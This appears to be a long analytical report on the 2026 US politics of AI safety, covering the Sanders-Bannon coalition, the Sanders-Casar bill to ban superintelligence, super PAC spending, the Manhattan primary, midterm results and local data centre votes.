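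Ethics, privacy and environmental groups do join coalitions on AI. Data & Society, Gebru's research institute, EPIC, Fight for the Future and Friends of the Earth signed a separate progressive statement published by the AI Now Institute. Some of these groups may be absent from the declaration because they don't want to be associated with Bannon, while others may find too little in it about the harms they work on. The companies are absent because the organisers didn't invite them.

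### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The Future of Life Institute brought its allies together in public on 15 September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The speakers included Sanders, Bannon, Blackburn, Roy, the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten, and Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. The Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, Salvatore Cordileone, and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals were also due to speak.

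*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders said regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue but "as American as apple pie". Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". They disagreed completely on China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole technology from the Chinese Communist Party, beginning with American chips.

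Bannon and Sanders also disagreed about who should act. Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Bannon thought Congress would take too long and called for "executive action". Sanders was about to introduce a bill. Trump could block either plan by refusing to sign an executive order or vetoing the bill.

Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. The organisers also announced a national walkout for 20 October and a coalition of more than 50 organisations to lobby state legislatures in January 2027.

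### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September and unveiled it on the 23rd. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The bill would ban the development of superintelligence and would pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* calls "the corporate death penalty".

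The bill's permanent ban is much stricter than the declaration, whose signatories asked for a prohibition that would end once scientists and the public were satisfied. Someone who hopes that a safe superintelligence will eventually cure diseases could sign the declaration and oppose the bill.

The definition also covers more than the bill's name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes both systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity and systems that could "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A model that wrote software, translated novels and prepared tax returns as well as people do might count as the second kind, even if it endangered no one. The best models on sale may already qualify, and the department's tasks would include supervising the destruction of superintelligence.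 Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI, but a lot would depend on how officials interpreted "broad range".

A narrower definition based only on dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, but officials would have to find those abilities before a company finished building the system. Casar and Sanders partly address this by also banning what they call precursors of superintelligence, such as the ability to help design biological weapons or to deceive people.

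Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). But the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and even sympathetic campaigners hesitated. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

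### Should socialists share a platform with Bannon?

Some socialists object to the alliance. In *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026), Joseph Kishore calls Bannon a fascist and accuses Sanders and the union leaders of "politically legitimizing the fascist right". He notes that another speaker, Amy Kremer, helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. He thinks the event diverts workers' anger into a movement that can't serve them.

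Kishore also objects to the host's funding. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it about $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. Speakers were therefore denouncing oligarchs at an event whose organiser had depended on billionaires. This is awkward, but Musk's 2015 gift doesn't give him control of the institute now, and many of the policies it supports would restrict his own AI business.

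Weingarten answered such critics by telling Nguyen that her union alone could put only so much pressure on lawmakers over children's safety, but that lawmakers would be nervous if other unions, religious organisations and some conservatives joined in. Javorsky repeatedly heard a more urgent argument from participants in New Orleans, who said that if people get AI wrong, they "will not have the luxury of debating all of those other issues".

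That argument is strong for someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and near, but it doesn't show why Sanders and Bannon had to appear at the same event. Politicians who detested each other defeated the ban on state AI laws by opposing it separately and voting the same way.

When Bannon appears at the same event as Sanders, Republican voters can see that worry about superintelligence doesn't belong to the other party. If only Sanders warned about it, they might turn against the idea because of who was promoting it, as they did with Democrats' messages about climate change. Nobody seems to have tested whether joint events prevent this. Such events could also lose support on the left, if immigrants' and civil rights groups stay away because of Bannon. Trade unions and churches could reduce that loss by campaigning for the same bill at separate events.

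### Can a coalition against something agree on a law?

Other sceptics accept the alliance but doubt that it can produce a law. Curi found that the speakers in Washington mostly wanted stronger safeguards but did not agree on which ones. Basu thinks a consensus on federal regulation is unlikely before early 2029, whoever controls Congress.

In the Senate of 2025 and 2026, Democrats and allied independents held 47 of the 100 seats, so they needed Republican votes to pass AI legislation. Removing the ban on state laws took 51 votes, which meant only four Republicans if all 47 agreed. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes, including at least 20 Republicans, along with two-thirds of the House. Even a bill that Trump was willing to sign would normally need 60 votes to get past a filibuster.

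Members of a coalition like this would also settle for different concessions. The tech right could offer parents' groups a strong child safety law in exchange for preemption, which would take away the state laws that AI safety groups rely on. Blackburn's brief compromise in 2025 was roughly this kind of deal. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, has said that parents like her won't accept a good law on children's online safety in return for "a bad AI law". If others hold to that, the coalition will be harder to break up.

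The disagreement over China may be smaller than it sounded in September. Sanders and Casar list export controls among the tools for preventing superintelligence abroad, so both sides could vote to restrict chip exports. The two sides would disagree if China offered a treaty. Inspectors would need access to Chinese data centres, and Xi would have little reason to admit them if Bannon's quarantine stayed in place whatever China did.

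The coalition's best reply to the sceptics is its plan to start with the states, where Trump has no veto and a law needs only one legislature and one governor. Florida's Republican governor already works with the Future of Life Institute, and California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic risk. This plan makes preemption matter more to the coalition than it did in July 2025. If Congress or the courts blocked state AI laws, the coalition's members would have to agree on a federal law.

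## Does taking a partisan side help or hurt the cause?

Taking a partisan side probably helps in states that one party controls and hurts in Washington, where an AI law needs either Donald Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Advocates disagree about the size of each effect. Many cite the 2026 elections, but it's hard to learn much about AI from the results because Democrats did so well that year.

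### Both parties, one party or neither

Advocates who want support from both parties fear that AI will become partisan, as climate change did when Republicans turned against climate action after years of agreement. They also have to deal with the government in power. A reader commenting on Transformer's website warned that "a purely lefty movement is not going to move a right wing administration". The reader thought populist conservatives would respond to warnings about both mass unemployment and extinction, provided that nobody bundled them with left-wing causes.

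The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026) that this fear of partisanship is overdone. In his view, taking up a truly popular issue improves a politician's image without hurting the issue's. He points out that Trump retreated on tariffs and on a federal crackdown in Minneapolis while Democrats were fiercely attacking him over both. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which record the number plates of passing cars, many right-wing social media users insulted him but agreed with him.

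These examples show that partisan attacks can work, but on tariffs, investors wanted the same thing as Democrats. Markets fell sharply before Trump suspended most of his new tariffs in April 2025. A pause in AI development, by contrast, would probably make share prices fall, and Lovely accepts that Trump would be very reluctant to do anything he thought bad for the stock market. The reaction to Sanders is weak evidence too, because conservatives who disliked the idea more once he backed it may have said nothing. Polls give Lovely better support so far, since conservatives' worry about extinction has held steady while liberals' has risen.

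Lovely doesn't want the movement to pick one party. He also favours funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk, and he doubts that many would refuse money from a donor who also supports the left. He and the advocates of bipartisanship disagree mainly about whether loud partisans do any harm.

Others would campaign against the companies. The manager of the winning campaign of Zohran Mamdani, New York's democratic socialist mayor, now advises Guardrails Alliance, an AI populist super PAC. In *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, the manager (themayadecline, 2026) argues that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction would also reduce AI companies' profits, so safety groups shouldn't expect any leading AI company, including Anthropic, to be an ally once serious limits are under discussion.

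That seems right for a pause or a ban, which would cost every leading company money. It's less convincing for weaker rules such as California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. Safety groups can probably work with a company on transparency, but they would be unwise to depend on its support for a pause.

An anti-corporate campaign needn't be partisan. The website of Alexander McCoy, an organiser who led the left coalition at the campaign group Humans First, describes the conflict as "not left versus right. It's bottom versus top." Guardrails Alliance said it would target both Democrats and Republicans (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). But some AI populists want the issue to be identified with Democrats, and a Republican who hears mostly Democrats attacking AI companies may not distinguish an anti-corporate campaign from a partisan one.

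How much partisanship hurts the cause depends on whose votes a law needs. Suppose a Democratic champion doubles the share of Democratic voters who press their representatives for an AI law, from 3% to 6%, but halves support for it among Republican politicians, from 40% to 20%. The law becomes more likely to pass in California, where Democrats hold the governorship and large majorities, but less likely in Florida, where Republicans are in charge. Democrats won control of Congress in November, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, but to pass a federal law they would still need the support of either Trump or many Republicans.

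### Alarm before allies

All these strategies need more people than the AI safety movement had in early 2026. In March, a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement warned the public before building a broad coalition to turn people's fear and anger into political action.

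The article connects frightening people without organising them to violence. In April someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly written about existential risk and posted on a public forum run by PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack. A single case can't show that this kind of fear leads to violence and, as Transformer also notes, decades of warnings about climate change haven't had that effect.

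There's better evidence that the movement was cut off from the public. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about their community's mistakes, the main complaints included insularity and overly theoretical arguments. Some activists now want to copy the climate movement's broad appeal, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Other advocates see climate change as a warning rather than a model.

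McCoy told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would draw far more people than protests about extinction. He thinks these problems share one cause, the power of billionaires who answer to nobody. Anton Leicht replies that a movement about everything may lose its central concern. The policies that attract a crowd aren't necessarily good ones, and legislators could satisfy the crowd without doing anything about extinction.

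In an example from Leicht's own commentary, a draft federal bill offered real safety gains in exchange for preempting many state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to the Public First political network, responded with advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Leicht, the advertisements linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings but didn't mention the draft's safety merits. He accepts that state laws are strong and that a better deal might come along, so the group may have been right to oppose the draft. But its advertisements gave no indication that the bill had anything to do with catastrophe.

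Populist language has its own risks. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

Writing from the left, Hauser (2026) argues in *Taking AI Safety Seriously* that safety advocates who believe their own warnings should sacrifice some of their other preferences. This is a fair challenge. A donor who expects a catastrophe but dislikes limits on data centres, for example, should probably accept them. But the challenge applies equally to progressives, who would have to tolerate Republican allies if they thought catastrophe likely.

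### Who paid for the election campaigns

AI money in 2026 went mainly through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot donate to candidates. The table below draws on Gage's post-election guide.

| Network | Main donors | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million together) | Support candidates of both parties who favour light regulation and preemption |
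| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to the network's nonprofit), Dario Amodei and other Anthropic staff | Support candidates of both parties who favour binding safety rules |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees, unions of teachers and professors | Attack candidates with AI industry backing |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | Attack opponents of AI regulation, all of them Republicans in November |

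By 6 November, the tech right's super PACs had spent $27.9 million on federal races, and those of the AI safety groups and AI populists had spent $44.4 million. Gage takes these figures from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which collects official filings. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a total of $79 million across 68 seats from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The two trackers may count different committees, since Transformer's follows a selected list, according to its *About This Tracker*.

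Campaigners for regulation spent about 60% more than Leading the Future, the industry group they had portrayed as a giant. The group had launched with around $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It finished with just over $20 million unspent. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that industry super PACs also changed tactics when they faced hostility from both parties.

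Public First's spending made it easier to see AI safety as one company's cause. White told NPR that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Guardrails Alliance has less of this problem, but it also has much less money, having launched with $5 million (Constantin, *Guardrails Alliance*, 2026).

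### The Manhattan primary

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. The district has the highest income per person in the country, according to WYSU (2026). Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, made AI regulation central to his campaign.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, while groups that wanted stronger safeguards spent about $19 million for him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Lower figures for his side usually cover only Public First, which spent about $15 million by Stan's account. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million. By early June, Transformer's tracker had recorded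 nearly $0.6 million from a smaller group, Dream NYC. These three sums total about $19.1 million.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39.1%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Safety and populist super PACs had spent more than two-fifths of their total for federal races that year on Bores.

But the result doesn't show that voters rejected AI safety, because Lasher had campaigned on it too, and after winning he pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation. He also had other advantages, including the backing of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. With Bloomberg's money added to Leading the Future's, outside spending was nearly equal, at about $18 million against Bores or for Lasher and $19 million for Bores.

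Voters also heard little about AI from Bores's opponents. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a supporter's forum post, complains that Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores's past work for the technology company Palantir without mentioning his position on AI safety. The group presumably left that position out because it thought it was popular.

In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either. His remark suggests that money from an AI company can damage the candidate it is meant to help, at least by giving a rival a line of attack. Employees of both companies had donated to Bores, though. By early June, OpenAI employees had given him $57,500, according to Transformer's tracker, even though their company's president was helping to pay for the attacks on him. Anthropic employees had given $186,000.

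Before the vote, Bores's supporters feared that his defeat would frighten other politicians away from regulating AI. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly trying to send such signals. The signal from Manhattan is ambiguous, because a state legislator could conclude that writing an AI safety law brings $8 million of attacks or that it brings $19 million of help. Bores didn't retreat, and by September he was trying to get Democrats to agree on AI, according to Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*.

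The primary shows how hard it is for a candidate to win on AI safety when the main rival supports it too. It can't be used to judge whether partisanship helps or hurts the cause, because both leading candidates were Democrats.

### What a Democratic wave hides

In November Democrats flipped more than 40 seats in the House. Candidates' party explains the results better than their views on AI do, though Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". The next table sorts the general election candidates Gage names, leaving out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

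| Network that backed the candidate | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Leading the Future | 1 won | 3 lost |

Of these 13 candidates, 12 fit the pattern of Democrats winning and Republicans losing, while eight fit the pattern of Public First's candidates winning and Leading the Future's losing. In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, a Republican backed by Public First.

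Backing Republicans didn't help the safety side in the 2026 election, as Gage concludes, but that isn't a good reason to abandon them. Most of the ones it backed would probably have lost that year whoever supported them, and Public First would still need Republican votes for a federal law. Even some industry donors seem to have cared more about party than about AI. Alliance for a Better Future, a group that favours AI development, backed two Republicans who lost. It spent about $1 million for Mike Rogers in Michigan, who had said that development must slow down, and $810,000 for Susan Collins in Maine, who had cosponsored the amendment to save state AI laws.

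The AI populists' record looks far more impressive, since all six of Tomorrow Together's targets and all five of Guardrails Alliance's lost. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so ten candidates lost, nine of them Republicans. If each of the nine had an 85% chance of losing without the attacks, and the races were independent, all nine would lose 23% of the time. The chance is higher in a wave election, because the same national mood hurts all nine.

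The wave is the weakest explanation for the defeat of the tenth loser, Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles. His loss is some evidence that AI populists can punish a Democrat, but a member of Congress can lose one election for many other reasons.

Super PACs can also improve their records by choosing easy races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, did this. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group that attacks candidates can improve its record in the same way by choosing candidates who are already likely to lose.

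A fairer test would compare each target with a similar Republican whom nobody attacked over AI. If, for example, the targets' margins fell by nine points and those of similar Republicans fell by eight, the attacks probably reduced the targets' margins by about one point at most. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It would be more useful than a list of winners because it could also show whether attacks from the left made Republican voters more loyal to their candidate.

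### Did voters care about AI?

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. In a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, only 1% named AI as the issue that drove their vote. Both figures can be right, because the pollsters asked different questions.

Voters in the exit poll could say that AI and data centres mattered and say the same of many other issues. If each voter considered seven issues and called four of them major factors, the average issue would be cited by 57% of voters. A score of 56% would then be ordinary, even if nobody put that issue first. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more voters in the actual poll cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than cited AI.

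Cygnal's question required voters to weigh AI against other issues. A voter whose electricity bill has risen because of a data centre might tell NBC that AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote and tell Cygnal that the main one was the cost of living. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so some of the 56% may have been thinking only about a data centre being built near their home.

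Other surveys suggest that AI was becoming more important to voters, though it started low. Before the June primary, Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue. Rogelberg reports that it still ranked only 29th out of 39. The incidents of that summer probably raised it further, but we can't tell by how much from a poll that asked different questions.

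Neither the 56% nor the 1% measures how many votes AI changed. A committed Democrat who hates data centres would have voted for the Democrat anyway. To estimate the effect, researchers could show voters pairs of hypothetical candidates whose party and position on AI vary at random, and ask which one they would choose. This would show how many Republicans would cross party lines over AI, and whether fewer would when the cautious candidate sounds like Sanders. That experiment would address the dispute between Lovely and his critics more directly than anything in the 2026 results.

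### Forty votes against data centres

Voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat after calling her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future's network had spent $4.8 million on Graham according to press reports, or $3.2 million according to official filings recorded by Transformer's tracker.

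The ballot measures are good evidence that many people will vote against the AI industry when the decision is local and the drawbacks are visible. They also fit Gage's view that AI populists and populist conservatives can win together on this issue. But campaigners usually try to put a measure on the ballot where opposition is already strong, so 40 wins out of 41 doesn't mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way.

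The votes on data centres are very weak evidence of worry about catastrophe. A resident who thinks extinction is science fiction could vote against a data centre because of its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills, while someone who fears extinction could vote for it because they think the company would otherwise build in the next county and train the same model there. A local refusal reduces the danger only if it delays or reduces the industry's total computing power, and even 40 refusals might not do that if enough other places approve data centres.

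Safety groups could still use data centre campaigns to meet people who would never attend a protest about superintelligence. They would then have to find out how many of those people also want limits on the AI itself. A ballot measure requiring outside tests of the most capable models would show this better than another vote on a data centre, because nobody could support it just to keep their electricity bill down.
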